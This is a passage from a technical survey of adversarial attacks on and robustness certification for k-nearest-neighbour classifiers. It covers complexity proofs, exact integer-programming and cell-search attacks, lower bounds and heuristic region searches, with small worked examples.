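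The minimum is 2.36, smaller than the 2.55 needed with one neighbour. The altered input at (2, 1.25) is only 0.25 from a₂, so a 1-NN classifier would still give it the original label. The next closest point is b₁, at 2.36, and b₂, a₁ and a₃ tie for third place at 3.25. A tiny further step makes b₂ the third neighbour, and the other class wins by two votes to one. With three neighbours, the attacker can leave a₂ among them and move up to get away from a₃, rather than down to get away from a₂ as with one neighbour.

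Raising k can therefore make an input easier to attack, although it raised ε* from 1 to 4 in the earlier example with four points on a line. The choice of excused point also matters, because an attacker who brought the right two other-class points close but excused a₃ instead of a₂ would find a change 34 per cent longer than the minimum.

### Polynomial for each k, but not for all k together

Barceló and colleagues prove that, with Euclidean distance, the attacker can find ε* in polynomial time for any fixed odd k. The proof uses the shorter list. For a fixed k, the number of programs is polynomial in n, and each program is a convex QP that takes polynomial time to solve. The total time is n^O(k), so the exponent grows in proportion to k.

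A better algorithm would keep k out of the exponent of n. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in f(k)·nᶜ steps, where f is any function of k and c is a constant. For n = 1,000 and k = 9, an algorithm that took 2ᵏn² steps would need about half a billion, while one that took nᵏ steps would need 10²⁷.

Barceló and colleagues also prove that the k-NN problem is W[1]-hard when k is the parameter, which makes such an algorithm unlikely. The class W[1] is the counterpart of NP in this setting. One of its hardest members is the clique problem, the problem of deciding whether a network contains k nodes that are all directly connected to one another. Checking every set of k nodes in a network of n nodes takes about nᵏ steps, and no known algorithm removes k from the exponent. Such an algorithm for the k-NN attack would also give one for the clique problem and every other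 problem in W[1].

Deciding whether some change of length at most r alters the label is NP-complete if k is part of the input, so that it can grow with the data set. The altered input is a short proof of a "yes" answer, but "no" answers probably don't all have short proofs, because if they did, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. With one neighbour, an attacker can prove a lower bound using at most one set of multipliers per other-class point. The same kind of proof for k neighbours needs a set of multipliers for every program on the list, unless some argument rules out many programs at once.

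### How an attack can find a clique

The hardness proof turns any clique problem into an attack on a k-NN classifier. It starts from a regular graph, in which every node has d connections. To test whether the graph contains a clique of q nodes, Barceló and colleagues build a classifier with k = 2q − 1, so that q votes form a majority.

Each of the graph's n nodes becomes an other-class training point, written as a list of zeros and ones. The list has one block of n positions for each node of the graph. In its own block, a node has ones at the positions of its neighbours in the graph. In every other block, it has a single one, at its own position. A final set of positions contains ones for all the nodes. Counting the positions where two lists differ gives the squared distance between them:

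- 2(n + d − 3) if the two nodes have a connection
- 2(n + d − 1) if they do not

In the final set of positions, every node's squared distance from the origin is also 2(n + d − 3). A clique of q nodes and the origin then form a regular simplex, the generalisation of an equilateral triangle, whose sides all equal this common distance, α.

The input is the origin, and the training set contains q same-class points there too. To win the vote, the attacker has to move to a place at least as close to some q other-class points as to the origin. If those points come from a clique, the best place is the centre of the simplex, at distance

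R = α√(q / (2(q + 1))).

If two of the nodes are not connected, their points are farther apart and harder to approach at once, so the shortest change is longer than R. A change of length at most R therefore exists exactly when the graph contains a clique of q nodes.

For example, a ring of four nodes has n = 4 and d = 2, so α = √6. For q = 2, a clique is a pair of connected nodes, and the classifier uses three neighbours. The attacker can reach a connected pair with a change of length √2 ≈ 1.41, but needs a change of length 1.60 to reach a pair on opposite sides of the ring.

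In larger graphs, the difference is far smaller. In a graph of 1,000 nodes with ten connections each, and with q = 3, even three nodes with no connections between them give a change only about 0.05 per cent longer than R. Any three nodes therefore bring the attacker within about 0.05 per cent of the minimum. The hard part is deciding whether the attacker can remove that last fraction of a per cent. This proof therefore gives no reason to think that a close approximation is hard to find, and Barceló and colleagues leave the approximation of their NP-hard problems to later work.

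The q identical points at the origin are not essential. Barceló and colleagues replace all but one of them with distinct points very close to the origin, which requires additional coordinates. The number of coordinates is polynomial in the size of the graph, as the proof requires, but it exceeds 10⁴⁰⁰ for a graph of ten nodes with three connections each and q = 3. Another construction might need far fewer.

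### Why others call the same problem intractable

Sitawarin and Wagner call the optimal attack on k-NN intractable for typical data sets, and Yang and colleagues consider it infeasible for large k. Barceló and colleagues call it tractable for every fixed k. Both descriptions are right, because in complexity theory a problem is tractable if it has a polynomial-time algorithm, however high the exponent. At a thousand programs per second, the 62 million programs for k = 3 and 1,000 training points would take 17 hours for a single input, and the 2.6 trillion for k = 5 would take about 82 years.

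The papers on attacks based their judgement on the number of regions. This is weak evidence by itself, because with one neighbour, sorting and screening removed almost all of the programs for an MNIST input. The reduction from cliques is a much better reason for pessimism, since under standard assumptions it rules out any shortcut that works on every data set as k grows. It does not rule out shortcuts for a particular k, so an algorithm for k = 3 or k = 5 that took far fewer than nᵏ steps would not contradict any of these results.

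A worst-case result does not show that typical data are hard. In the reduction, all points from other classes are equally far from the input, and all sets of them are almost equally good candidates, so sorting and screening are useless. In real data, some of those points are usually much closer than others, so screening has a better chance of working. Sitawarin and colleagues consider it extremely unlikely that a search would have to visit every cell in practice.

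That is an unproven judgement about data, though. Screening succeeds with one neighbour, but we can't infer from this how many sets of points would survive it for k = 5. Distances between points also tend to become more similar as dimensions increase, which makes real high-dimensional data a little more like the hard cases.

### Other distances: ℓ1 and binary features

When ℓ1 distance both ranks the neighbours and measures the change, the NP-completeness already noted for one neighbour extends to every odd k, even with only (k + 1)/2 training points in each class. The difficulty comes from the shape of a single cell, not from the number of sets of neighbours, because the problem is already hard for k = 1 with only two training points.

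Barceló and colleagues prove this with a version of the knapsack problem. Each item i has a weight wᵢ and a value vᵢ, and the question is whether a knapsack of limited capacity can hold items worth at least half the total value. The attack has one coordinate per item and starts at zero. The other-class point has wᵢ in coordinate i, and the same-class point has wᵢ − γvᵢ, where γ is a small positive constant.

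Moving a coordinate from zero to wᵢ adds wᵢ to the size of the perturbation and shifts the comparison between the two training points in the attacker's favour by an amount proportional to vᵢ. Stopping short of the same-class point's coordinate gains nothing. The label changes once the values of the moved coordinates make up half of the total value, so the attacker must reach that threshold with the least total weight, which is a knapsack problem. For larger k, the proof adds (k − 1)/2 points of each class near the input. These are always among the k closest, so their votes cancel and the original two points decide the label. Knapsack problems are easy when the weights are small whole numbers, so the proof's hard cases need coordinates with many digits.

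The other NP-complete case is binary features with Hamming distance, which counts the positions where two lists of zeros and ones differ. This result also holds for every odd k ≥ 1. Hamming distance equals squared Euclidean distance here, so each comparison between two training points is still a linear inequality. The difficulty comes from requiring the altered input to consist of zeros and ones too. The nearest point of a polyhedron usually has fractional coordinates, and rounding them can take the input out of the polyhedron.

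The proof for binary features starts from vertex cover, the problem of finding a small set of nodes that includes at least one end of every connection in a network. In outline, each node becomes a feature and each connection becomes a same-class training point. The attacker chooses a node by flipping its feature, and must choose at least one end of a connection to get far enough away from the corresponding training point. For larger k, the attacker may leave (k − 1)/2 connections uncovered, because that many same-class points can remain close.

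Barceló and colleagues do not determine the problem's complexity for the other ℓp distances with p > 2. They ask whether the problem is tractable only for Euclidean distance.

### Solvers for binary features

An NP-complete problem may still be solvable at useful sizes. Barceló and colleagues tested two kinds of general-purpose solver on binary data, but only for k = 1.

The first method is an integer quadratic program, which minimises a quadratic function over variables that must be whole numbers. It minimises the number of flipped features while requiring the nearest other-class point to be closer to the altered input than the nearest same-class point. Additional zero-or-one variables select the nearest point in each class.

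The second method uses a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. An altered input is closer to point a than to point c if it agrees with a on more than half of the positions where a and c differ. The method's solver accepts such counting conditions directly, and one condition for each pair of points from opposite classes is enough to describe the attack. The solver only determines whether an attack with at most r flips exists, so a binary search over r finds the minimum.

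On a 2020 laptop, these methods handled data with hundreds of features and about a thousand points in under two minutes. In one MNIST example with black-and-white pixels, the smallest change that turned a 4 into a 9 flipped 13 pixels. The integer program scaled much better than the SAT solver on random data, but the integer-programming software ran on eight threads and the SAT solver on one. These experiments show that binary features are manageable at this scale with one neighbour, but they did not test several neighbours.

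### One integer program instead of many convex ones

Research on explaining classifiers has produced exact methods for larger k. Researchers in this field call the altered input a counterfactual explanation. It shows what would have had to be different for the classifier to give another answer, such as approving a loan instead of refusing it. Finding the smallest such change is the same problem the attacker solves, but for a different purpose. The explanation may have to meet extra constraints, such as that a person's age can only increase, which play the same role as limits on pixel values.

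*Explainable Data-Driven Optimization* (Forel, Parmentier and Vidal, 2023) introduced an integer-programming model for nearest-neighbour predictors. *Optimal counterfactual explanations for k-Nearest Neighbors using Mathematical Optimization and Constraint Programming* (Contardo, Fukasawa and colleagues, 2023) gave faster ways to solve it for two classes, using ℓ1 distance both to find the neighbours and to measure the change to the input.

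The model has a variable λᵢ for each training point, equal to 1 if the point is among the k closest to the altered input and 0 otherwise. A further variable, Δ, is the radius that separates these k points from the rest. The constraints are:

- If λᵢ = 1, point i is at distance at most Δ.
- If λᵢ = 0, point i is at distance at least Δ.
- Exactly k of the λᵢ equal 1, and at most (k − 1)/2 of those belong to same-class points.

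This is a mixed-integer program, because the λᵢ must be whole numbers while the coordinates of the altered input are continuous. The solver chooses the neighbours and the change together. It first lets the λᵢ take fractional values, which makes the problem easier and gives a lower bound on ε*. It then splits the problem into cases, such as λ₁ = 0 and λ₁ = 1, and drops any case whose lower bound exceeds the size of the smallest change found so far, which can rule out many sets of neighbours at once.

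This works well only if the lower bounds are good, and here they are poor. To make a constraint apply only when λᵢ = 1, the model adds M(1 − λᵢ) to its right-hand side, where M is a large number. At a fractional value such as λᵢ = ½, the added term is so large that the constraint has no effect. Contardo and colleagues found that the initial lower bound was often exactly zero.

They improved the method in two ways. First, they removed training points that are too far away to matter. Suppose the attacker already has a successful change of length D, and the k-th closest training point to the original input is at distance s. By the triangle inequality, any input within D of the original has at least k training points within s + D, and a training point farther than s + 2D from the original is more than s + D from that input. Such a point cannot be among the k closest, so the solver can ignore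 it. This extends the stopping rule for one neighbour and works for any distance metric.

The second method solves a simplified problem and refines it. It leaves out most of the same-class points and puts the other-class points into groups. If the nearest member of a group is close enough, the whole group counts towards the vote. Both simplifications make the attack easier, so the size of the resulting perturbation is a lower bound on ε*. If the perturbation also changes the real classifier's label, it is optimal. Otherwise, the method finds the perturbed point's true k nearest neighbours, adds any missing same-class points among them to the problem, splits the groups that contain the other-class neighbours, and solves again.

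Contardo and colleagues tested these methods on nine data sets, with up to 4,000 points and k = 5, 15, 25 and 35. The average time fell from 780 seconds for the original model to 451 seconds for the best combination. Both figures are geometric means, which give less weight to very slow runs, and runs that reached the one-hour limit were counted as one hour. The true averages are therefore higher if any runs reached the limit.

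The fastest version used a constraint-programming solver, which fixes variables one at a time and works out what each choice implies for the others. Such solvers accept only whole numbers, so Contardo and colleagues scaled and rounded the coordinates. Rounding can exclude some solutions, and the result is optimal only for the rounded problem.

These times are short given the number of possible sets of neighbours. With 500 points and k = 5, there are about 255 billion sets, and checking them at a thousand per second would take eight years. The averages are well below an hour, so the solvers must have finished many of the problems by ruling out most sets without examining them. This is the best evidence here that the worst case is a poor predictor of running time on real data with several neighbours. However, it comes from small tabular datasets, and a solver that takes minutes per input would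 be slow to run on thousands of test images.

In *Nearest Neighbors Counterfactuals*, Magagnini and De Leone (2025) also treat the two-class problem as an optimisation problem and test their method on artificial and real data. According to Barceló and colleagues, the algorithm is very similar to their own list of convex programs but lacks a running-time analysis.

Carrizosa, De Leone and Magagnini (2025), in *Counterfactual explanations with the k-Nearest Neighborhood classifier and uncertain data*, extend this model to measurements that may contain errors. They replace each training point with a small region, such as a ball or a box, and define the distance between two regions as the distance between their closest points. This makes some constraints non-convex, and they found that solving the problem exactly took too much computation even for small data sets.

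They instead use a local search that begins at the closest training example the classifier already gives the desired label, so it has a successful change from the start. The search moves this example by a random amount, finds its k nearest neighbours, and checks whether their majority label is the desired one. If so, it solves a small optimization problem to find the closest input to the original that keeps those neighbours nearer than a selection of same-class points. Any improvement becomes the new starting point, and the random moves get larger when the search stops improving. The result is an upper bound on the minimum, but the search provides no lower bound to show how much shorter the change could be.

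## Guaranteed bounds and outward search for several neighbours

A lower bound for several neighbours has to cover every set of points that could win the vote, and there are usually too many sets to check one at a time. Wang and colleagues cover them all with a single formula, which takes barely longer to compute for 99 neighbours than for three. Sitawarin and colleagues search outward from the input, one cell at a time, and can find ε* exactly without examining any cell farther from the input than that.

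### A lower bound from sorted distances

Let q = (k + 1)/2, the number of votes that make a majority. For a same-class point xᵢ and an other-class point xⱼ, let Cᵢⱼ be the one-constraint bound from the case of one neighbour. This is the distance from z to the bisector of the two points, or zero if z is already on xⱼ's side. Wang and colleagues make two selections from these numbers:

1. For each other-class point xⱼ, take the q-th largest Cᵢⱼ over all same-class points, and call it Dⱼ.
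2. Take the q-th smallest Dⱼ over all other-class points. This is a lower bound on ε*.

The proof uses the fact that, with two classes, the attacker may ignore q − 1 same-class points but needs q other-class points that are at least as close to the altered input as all the remaining same-class points. Let xⱼ be one of these q other-class points. The altered input must reach xⱼ's side of the bisector between xⱼ and each remaining same-class point, so the change is at least as long as the largest Cᵢⱼ among those points. The attacker does best by ignoring the q − 1 points with the largest Cᵢⱼ, which leaves the q-th largest, Dⱼ, as a lower bound on the length of the change.

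The same is true of each of the q chosen points, so the change is at least as long as the largest of their Dⱼ. The largest of any q of the Dⱼ is at least the q-th smallest in the whole list, so no choice of points allows a change shorter than the bound.

In the worked example with k = 3, q is 2, and the distances are:

| Other-class point | Bisector with a₁ | Bisector with a₂ | Bisector with a₃ | Second largest |
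|---|---|---|---|---|
| b₁ | 1.500 | 2.460 | 1.414 | 1.500 |
| b₂ | 2.000 | 3.162 | 2.357 | 2.357 |

The second smallest number in the last column gives a bound of 2.357, and the exact minimum is 2.358. They are this close partly by luck. The bound comes from the bisector of b₂ and a₃, whose nearest point to z is (1.96, 1.31), and the best attack happens to end very near that point, at (2, 1.25).

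The bound can fall short of ε* for two reasons. It is calculated from one bisector at a time, although the altered input may have to cross several at once. It also lets the attacker ignore different same-class points for each xⱼ, although a real attack has to ignore the same ones for all q. In the example, the attacker's best choice for both b₁ and b₂ is to ignore a₂, so the second reason has no effect.

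In the graphs from the hardness proof, every Dⱼ is α/2, where α is the distance from the input to each other-class point, so the bound is also α/2. If the graph contains a clique of q nodes, the true minimum is α√(q/(2(q + 1))). This is 15 per cent above the bound for q = 2, and the difference approaches 41 per cent as q grows. The bound is α/2 whether or not the graph contains such a clique, so it can't be used to detect one.

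### What the bound costs and where it applies

k only determines which Cᵢⱼ the formula selects. Finding the q-th largest number in a list takes time proportional to the length of the list, whatever q is, so the running time depends on how many pairs there are of one same-class point and one other-class point. An MNIST digit has about 6,000 × 54,000, or 324 million, such pairs. The distances between training points are the same for every input, so they can be computed just once if there is enough memory to store them.

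Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) note in *Provably Robust Metric Learning* that using only some of the same-class points can save time. This can only lower the bound, because it removes constraints on the attacker. Leaving out other-class points is not safe, because it could push the q-th smallest Dⱼ above ε*.

The formula also gives a valid bound for more than two classes if all labels other than the original one are treated as a single class. The original label wins whenever it has q votes, so a successful attack must leave it with at most q − 1. At least q of the neighbours must then have other labels, and the proof uses only this condition. With more than two classes, the condition no longer guarantees a successful attack, because the q votes may be split among several labels and the original label may still win, so the bound may be looser.

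The cruder triangle-inequality bound extends to several neighbours in the same way, using the q-th closest point of each kind instead of the closest. In the example, it is (5 − 2.24)/2 = 1.38. Computing it takes only n distances and, as with one neighbour, the bound does not depend on Euclidean geometry.

### Using the bound to choose a metric

*Provably Robust Metric Learning* extends the bound to classifiers that rank neighbours by Mahalanobis distance, while still measuring the change to the input in ℓ2. If D_M(u, v) = (u − v)ᵀM(u − v) is the squared distance, the bound for one pair of points becomes

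Cᵢⱼ = (D_M(z, xⱼ) − D_M(z, xᵢ)) / (2‖M(xⱼ − xᵢ)‖),

or zero if this is negative. The two selections stay the same. Multiplying M by a constant changes the numerator and denominator equally, so a metric can't appear more robust just by making all distances larger.

The bound is an explicit formula in M, so gradient steps on M can raise it for the training points. Repeating the full double selection during training would be slow, so the method randomly draws one of the ten nearest same-class points and one of the ten nearest other-class points. It then adjusts M to increase the training point's distance to the bisector of these two points.

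The experiments with 11 neighbours show how much uncertainty the bound leaves. A test input counts towards the certified error at radius r if the classifier gets it wrong or the lower bound is no more than r. It counts towards the attack error if the classifier gets it wrong or an attack succeeds with a change of at most r. The true robust error is between the two. For a radius of 1 on MNIST, the results were:

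| Metric | Attack error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 10.4% | 36.0% |
| Learned for robustness | 7.7% | 27.6% |

The learned metric does better in both columns, but the ranges overlap, so these figures do not prove that it is more robust than Euclidean distance. The comparison with large margin nearest neighbour, a metric trained only for accuracy, is clearer. At radius 1.5, its attack error was 77.5 per cent and the robust metric's certified error was 53.7 per cent, so the robust metric is better at that radius, apart from sampling error. With one neighbour, where the errors are exact, the robust metric also beats Euclidean distance at radius 1, with an error of 22.2 per cent against 27.4 per cent.

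Even at radius zero, the certified error for Euclidean distance was 3.8 per cent, although the classifier mislabelled only 3.1 per cent of the digits. One cause is that the lower bound is zero whenever at least six of the 11 neighbours have other labels. With ten classes, a digit can still get the right label with five votes or fewer.

*Towards Certified Robustness of Distance Metric Learning* (2020) uses a similar idea for a different purpose. It adds a training objective that enlarges the ball around each training example within which the label of the nearest neighbour cannot change. This objective can be added to existing methods that learn from triplets of points, and in experiments it improved accuracy on both clean and noisy data.

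### Certificates for a fixed radius

A separate line of work checks whether any change within a given region could alter the label. Ranzato (2024), in *Robustness verification of k-nearest neighbors by abstract interpretation*, adapts a technique from program analysis that runs a program on an approximate description of a whole set of inputs. The resulting tool, kNAVe, returns a set containing every label the classifier could give within the region, and possibly some it could not, according to its software repository (abstract-machine-learning, *Robustness Verification of k-Nearest Neighbors*). If the set has only one label, no change within the region can alter the prediction.

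The simplest such description is an interval for each feature. A plain interval calculation finds the smallest and largest possible distance to each training point, and treats one point as closer than another only if their ranges do not overlap. In the worked example with k = 3, suppose each coordinate can change by up to r. The squared distance to b₂ can fall to (5 − r)², while the squared distance to a₂ can rise to (2 + r)² + (1 + r)². Only up to r = 1.165 can the calculation guarantee that a₁ and a₂ are both closer than b₂, and hence that the label is safe.

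The true ℓ∞ minimum is 2, and the ℓ∞ version of Wang and colleagues' formula also gives 2. The interval calculation does worse because it combines distances from two different positions of the input. The distance to b₂ is smallest at the right edge of the region, and the distance to a₂ is largest at the lower left corner. Ranzato also uses zonotopes, polytopes whose coordinates are linear functions of shared unknowns. Zonotopes can represent some of the dependence between features that intervals lose.

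A certifier is sound if it never approves an input that an allowed change could flip, and complete if it approves every input that no allowed change can flip. *Exact Robustness Certification of k-Nearest Neighbors* (Ranzato, Shakeel and Zanella, 2025) describes earlier k-NN certifiers as sound but incomplete, and presents one that is both sound and complete. It divides the space into hypercubes and builds a graph of which training points can come before which others in order of closeness to the input. They report experiments in which it certifies significantly more inputs than earlier methods and still scales to widely used data sets. But for changes measured in ℓ2, the reduction from cliques makes it very unlikely that any sound and complete certifier could be fast on all data for large k.

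A complete certifier can also find ε* to any desired precision. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of certified neural networks, notes that repeated calls can narrow down the robustness radius by bisection. For example, if ε* is known to be between 2 and 3, the first call tests 2.5 and rules out half the range. Seven calls leave a range of less than 0.01.

### Searching outward, cell by cell

Sitawarin and colleagues' attack, GeoAdEx, uses the search order of GeoCert, an algorithm for ReLU neural networks from *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (2019). A ReLU network also divides the input space into convex polyhedra and is linear within each one.

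A facet is a flat (d − 1)-dimensional piece of a cell's boundary. Each facet of an order-k cell lies on the bisector between a point xᵢ in the cell's set of k neighbours and a point xⱼ outside it, where the two points tie as k-th nearest neighbour. Crossing the facet therefore replaces xᵢ with xⱼ and leaves the other k − 1 neighbours unchanged. A facet is adversarial if it leads from a cell with the original label to one with a different label.

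The exact version of GeoAdEx works as follows:

1. Find the k nearest neighbours of z, which define the starting cell.
2. Compute the distance from z to each facet of that cell, and put the facets in a priority queue, a list from which the program always removes the nearest item first.
3. Remove the nearest facet. If it is adversarial, stop: its distance is ε*, and its nearest point to z gives the attack.
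4. Otherwise, look at the cell on the other side. If the search has not visited it before, add its facets to the queue.
5. Return to step 3.

Each distance is measured in a straight line from z, not along a path through the cells. It is measured to the facet itself, which may be only a small part of its bisector.

In the worked example with k = 3, the starting cell has three facets, and its neighbours are a₁, a₂ and a₃. Crossing a facet replaces one of these neighbours with b₁. The facet for a₃ is 1.41 from z, the one for a₁ is 1.50 away, and the one for a₂ is 2.92 away. The bisector of a₂ and b₁ is 2.46 from z, but its nearest point to z is outside the cell.

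The search removes four facets:

| Point replaced | Distance | Neighbours on the other side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₃ by b₁ | 1.41 | a₁, a₂, b₁ | original label, new cell |
| a₁ by b₁ | 1.50 | a₂, a₃, b₁ | original label, new cell |
| a₁ by a₃ | 1.58 | a₂, a₃, b₁ | cell already visited |
| a₁ by b₂ | 2.36 | a₂, b₁, b₂ | new label, stop |

The last facet gives the attack (2, 1.25), the same answer as solving the full list of convex programs. The facet's nearest point to z is a corner of the adversarial cell. Another facet of that cell, where b₂ replaces a₃, is equally close to z, so either facet could leave the queue first.

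For images, GeoCert can restrict its search to valid pixel values by intersecting each polyhedral cell with a box. The search requires that the cells meet only along shared faces, and *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* proves that this remains true after the intersection.

### Why the first adversarial facet is the nearest

The queue always releases the nearest facet it contains, but the nearest adversarial facet may not be in the queue yet. The search is exact only if no facet that enters later can be nearer than one that has already left.

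Suppose the search removed a facet at distance r before a nearer facet F. The straight line from z to the nearest point of F crosses a sequence of facets, from one cell to the next, until it reaches F. Consider the first facet on this line that the search had not yet removed. It must have been in the queue, because the search had already visited the cell before it. Its distance from z is at most the length of the line up to the crossing, which is less than r. The search should therefore have removed it before the facet at distance r, which is a contradiction.

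If the line passes through a corner where several facets meet, moving its endpoint very slightly avoids the problem.

The same argument shows that the search finds ε*. The line from z to the nearest adversarial input passes only through cells with the original label and ends at an adversarial facet. That facet is at distance ε*, and no adversarial facet is nearer. The search removes facets from the queue in order of distance, so the first adversarial facet it removes is at distance ε*.

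If the search stops early, the distance of the nearest facet still in the queue is a lower bound on ε*, because the search would already have removed any closer adversarial facet. The distance of any adversarial facet in the queue is an upper bound, because the attacker can cross that facet. In the example, the search finds the best attack when it visits its second cell and adds the facet at 2.36 to the queue. The remaining steps only raise the lower bound to 2.36, which proves that no shorter attack exists.

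This proof can take a long time because the search has to visit every cell with the original label that is nearer than ε*, including cells unlikely to lead to an attack. An input far from any adversarial cell may have an enormous number of such cells around it, so the inputs that are hardest to attack also tend to take longest. Wang and colleagues' formula gives a lower bound without visiting any cells. In the example this bound is 2.357, while the search's own lower bound is only 1.50 after its first step. An attacker who used both could stop at that point, knowing that the attack of length 2.358 is at most 0.001 longer than the shortest possible one.

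### Did earlier methods give both bounds?

Wang and colleagues published a lower bound for k-NN with any odd k, together with an attack that solves a few of the convex programs and so gives an upper bound. They reported both bounds for up to nine neighbours, and the gap between them widened as k increased. Sitawarin and colleagues later claimed, incorrectly, that no earlier method gave both bounds for k-NN.

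The exact version of GeoAdEx has an advantage over that pair of methods because its lower bound rises as it runs and eventually meets the upper bound at ε*. The formula's lower bound is fixed, so more computing time cannot tighten it. The later integer programs of Contardo and colleagues share GeoAdEx's advantage.

### Finding the facets of a cell

A cell has up to k(n − k) bisectors that could contain a facet, but many may not touch the cell. A bisector is active if it contains a facet of the cell. In the example, only three of the starting cell's six candidate bisectors are active. The bisector of a₁ and b₂ is the vertical line at 2, but the cell ends at 1.5, where b₁ becomes closer than a₁. Crossing directly from the starting cell to one that contains b₂ would therefore be a mistake in the search.

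To test the bisector of xᵢ and xⱼ, look for an input that lies on it and also satisfies all the cell's other inequalities. If there is none, the bisector is inactive. The same convex program can find the distance to the facet:

minimise ½‖δ‖² subject to ‖z + δ − xᵢ‖ = ‖z + δ − xⱼ‖ and the cell's other inequalities.

The squared terms cancel, so the equality is linear in δ. This is therefore a QP like those for one neighbour, and coordinate ascent on the dual can solve it. If the bisector is inactive, the program has no solution and the dual value can rise without limit. Stopping early, as with one neighbour, also handles this case. Once the dual value is high enough to rule out a change shorter than the best attack so far, the facet is either too far away or nonexistent, and the search can discard it.

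Testing every candidate for every cell would still be slow, so Sitawarin and colleagues use a theorem to reduce the number of candidates. If crossing a facet of an order-k cell brings xⱼ into the set of nearest neighbours, then the ordinary (order-1) Voronoi cell of xⱼ must border the ordinary cell of at least one of the k points already in the set.

To see why, suppose an input starts at a point p on the facet, where xⱼ ties for k-th place, and moves in a straight line to xⱼ. At each position, the ball centred on the input with xⱼ on its surface lies inside the corresponding ball at p. Any training point closer than xⱼ at some position was therefore also closer at p, so it belongs to the original set of k points. At the end of the line, xⱼ is the closest point. When it first becomes the closest, it ties with a point from the original set, and no other training point is closer than those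 two. The ordinary cells of the two points therefore meet there.

An attacker can compute the borders between ordinary cells once, before the search, and reuse them for every input and every k. From a given order-k cell, the only points that could enter are those whose ordinary cells border the ordinary cell of one of its k points. The attacker still has to test these points, because the theorem's condition is necessary but not sufficient. In the example, the ordinary cell of b₂ borders those of a₂ and a₃, but b₂ cannot enter directly from the starting cell.

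The saving depends on the number of dimensions. In the plane, an ordinary cell has fewer than six neighbours on average, however many training points there are. In high dimensions, a cell may border nearly all the others. If every ranking of the training points occurs somewhere, every pair of ordinary cells shares a border, so the theorem excludes nothing.

### The approximate version

For larger problems, Sitawarin and colleagues treat only the m nearest points as possible neighbours, usually with m = 20, and stop the search after 100 seconds per input. Before searching, they run a gradient attack to get an initial upper bound. The search can then ignore any facet farther away than this bound. In the example, an initial attack of length 2.6 would keep the facet at 2.92 out of the queue.

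With only a time limit, the search may not find the shortest attack, but its lower bound remains valid because the queue is still complete up to that distance. Restricting the possible neighbours to m points can leave out the nearest facet, or one that leads to the nearest adversarial cell. The first adversarial facet to leave the queue may then be farther away than ε*, and the distance to the nearest facet in the queue is no longer a guaranteed lower bound.

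In the example, b₂ is the farthest of the five training points from z, but with k = 3 the attacker can't succeed without it. A search that left out b₂ would never find an adversarial facet. The attacker would have only the gradient attack's result, and an empty queue would not prove that the label was safe.

A change found by the restricted search may not be a valid attack, because a training point that the search left out can be among the true neighbours of the altered input. Suppose k = 1 and z = (0, 0), with same-class points at (−3, 0) and (2, 3.5) and an other-class point at (0, 4). A search that leaves out (2, 3.5), the farthest of the three from z, finds an adversarial facet whose nearest point to z is (0.42, 0.56). The label does not change there, because the omitted point is closer to (0.42, 0.56) than either of the others.

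The attacker therefore has to check each result by ranking all n training points by distance from the altered input. A change that passes is a valid attack, so its length is an upper bound on ε*. If no such change is shorter than the one from the gradient attack, the attacker can still use the gradient attack's result.

Increasing m makes the search less likely to miss an important facet, but it also means solving more programs for each cell, so more searches reach the 100-second time limit. A larger m can therefore give a worse attack, because the search may not get as far from the input before time runs out. The best m depends on the data and on k. Even a search that finishes within the limit may not have found the minimum, because it may have missed a facet on the best route.

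Anyone who uses the approximate version to measure robustness therefore needs a lower bound from another method. The formula of Wang and colleagues can provide one because it uses all the training points and does not depend on which cells the search has visited.

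## Heuristics that solve the program for only some regions

An attacker who needs only an upper bound on ε* can pick a few regions with a different label, solve one convex program for each, and keep the shortest change. The choice of regions determines how close the bound is to ε*. One method starts from the regions that contain nearby training points. Another starts from a group of other-class points and then decides which same-class points to ignore.

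### The region-based attack

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Non-Parametric Methods*, an earlier version of their paper on non-parametric classification, describe an attack for any classifier that divides the input space into polyhedra. They call a classifier (s, m)-decomposable if s convex polyhedra fill the whole space, at most m linear inequalities define each one, and the predicted label is constant inside each. The values of s and m depend on the classifier:

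| Classifier | Regions (s) | Constraints per region (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1-NN with n training points | n | n − 1 |
| k-NN with n training points | C(n, k) | k(n − k) |
| Decision tree of depth D with L leaves | L | D |
| Ensemble of T such trees | Lᵀ | DT |

A decision tree fits the definition because each path from the root to a leaf consists of at most D tests, each a linear inequality. A region of an ensemble combines one leaf from each tree, so ten trees with 32 leaves each have up to 32¹⁰ regions, or about 10¹⁵. Many of these combinations contain no inputs because their tests contradict each other. Yang and colleagues found that most combinations were empty in random forests trained on real data.

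The exact region-based attack solves the convex program for every region whose label differs from f(z). Yang and colleagues prove that it finds the optimal adversarial example in time s·poly(m, d) for changes measured in ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞. The polyhedral regions fill the space, so the nearest input with a different label lies in one of them, and solving that region's program finds it. Each program takes time polynomial in m and d, and there are at most s of them. For k-NN with a fixed k, the total time is polynomial in n and d, even with more than two classes.

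### Searching only the regions that contain training points

For k-NN with several neighbours, and for random forests, Yang and colleagues use an approximate version:

1. Find the training points to which the classifier gives a label other than f(z).
2. Take the s′ of these that are closest to z, measured in the perturbation norm.
3. Find the region that contains each one. For k-NN, its k neighbours are the training point itself and the k − 1 training points nearest to it.
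4. Solve the convex program for each of these regions and keep the shortest change.

In the experiments with three neighbours, s′ was 50 and the largest training sets had 2,000 points. A set of that size allows up to 1,331,334,000 order-3 cells, but the approximate attack solves at most 50 programs, with up to 5,991 constraints each. It often solves fewer because several training points can lie in the same region.

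With one neighbour, every training point has its own cell, so the attack is exact if s′ is large enough, but with several neighbours it is not exact even if it uses every training point. Yang and colleagues point this out and note that most regions contain no training data.

### What this search misses

The approximate attack can reach an order-k cell only if the cell's set consists of a training point and its k − 1 nearest neighbours. There are at most n such sets, whatever k is. With 500 points in each of two classes, and a classifier that labels all of them correctly, the attack can search at most 500 cells, while there can be as many as 83 million adversarial cells for k = 3 and 4.1 trillion for k = 5.

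Sitawarin and colleagues call this limit a fundamental flaw. When they repeatedly doubled the number of regions to search, the attack ran out of regions on two small data sets, and they could not make it use more computing time. They also object that the number of missed cells grows exponentially with k. This growth alone does not make the attack weak, because a missed cell only matters if it is closer to the input than every cell the attack searches.

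Such cells exist, and a one-dimensional example shows why. Ten same-class points lie at 0, −1, …, −9, ten other-class points lie at 10, 11, …, 19, and the input is at 0. The label changes at 5 for every odd k up to 9, so ε* is 5.

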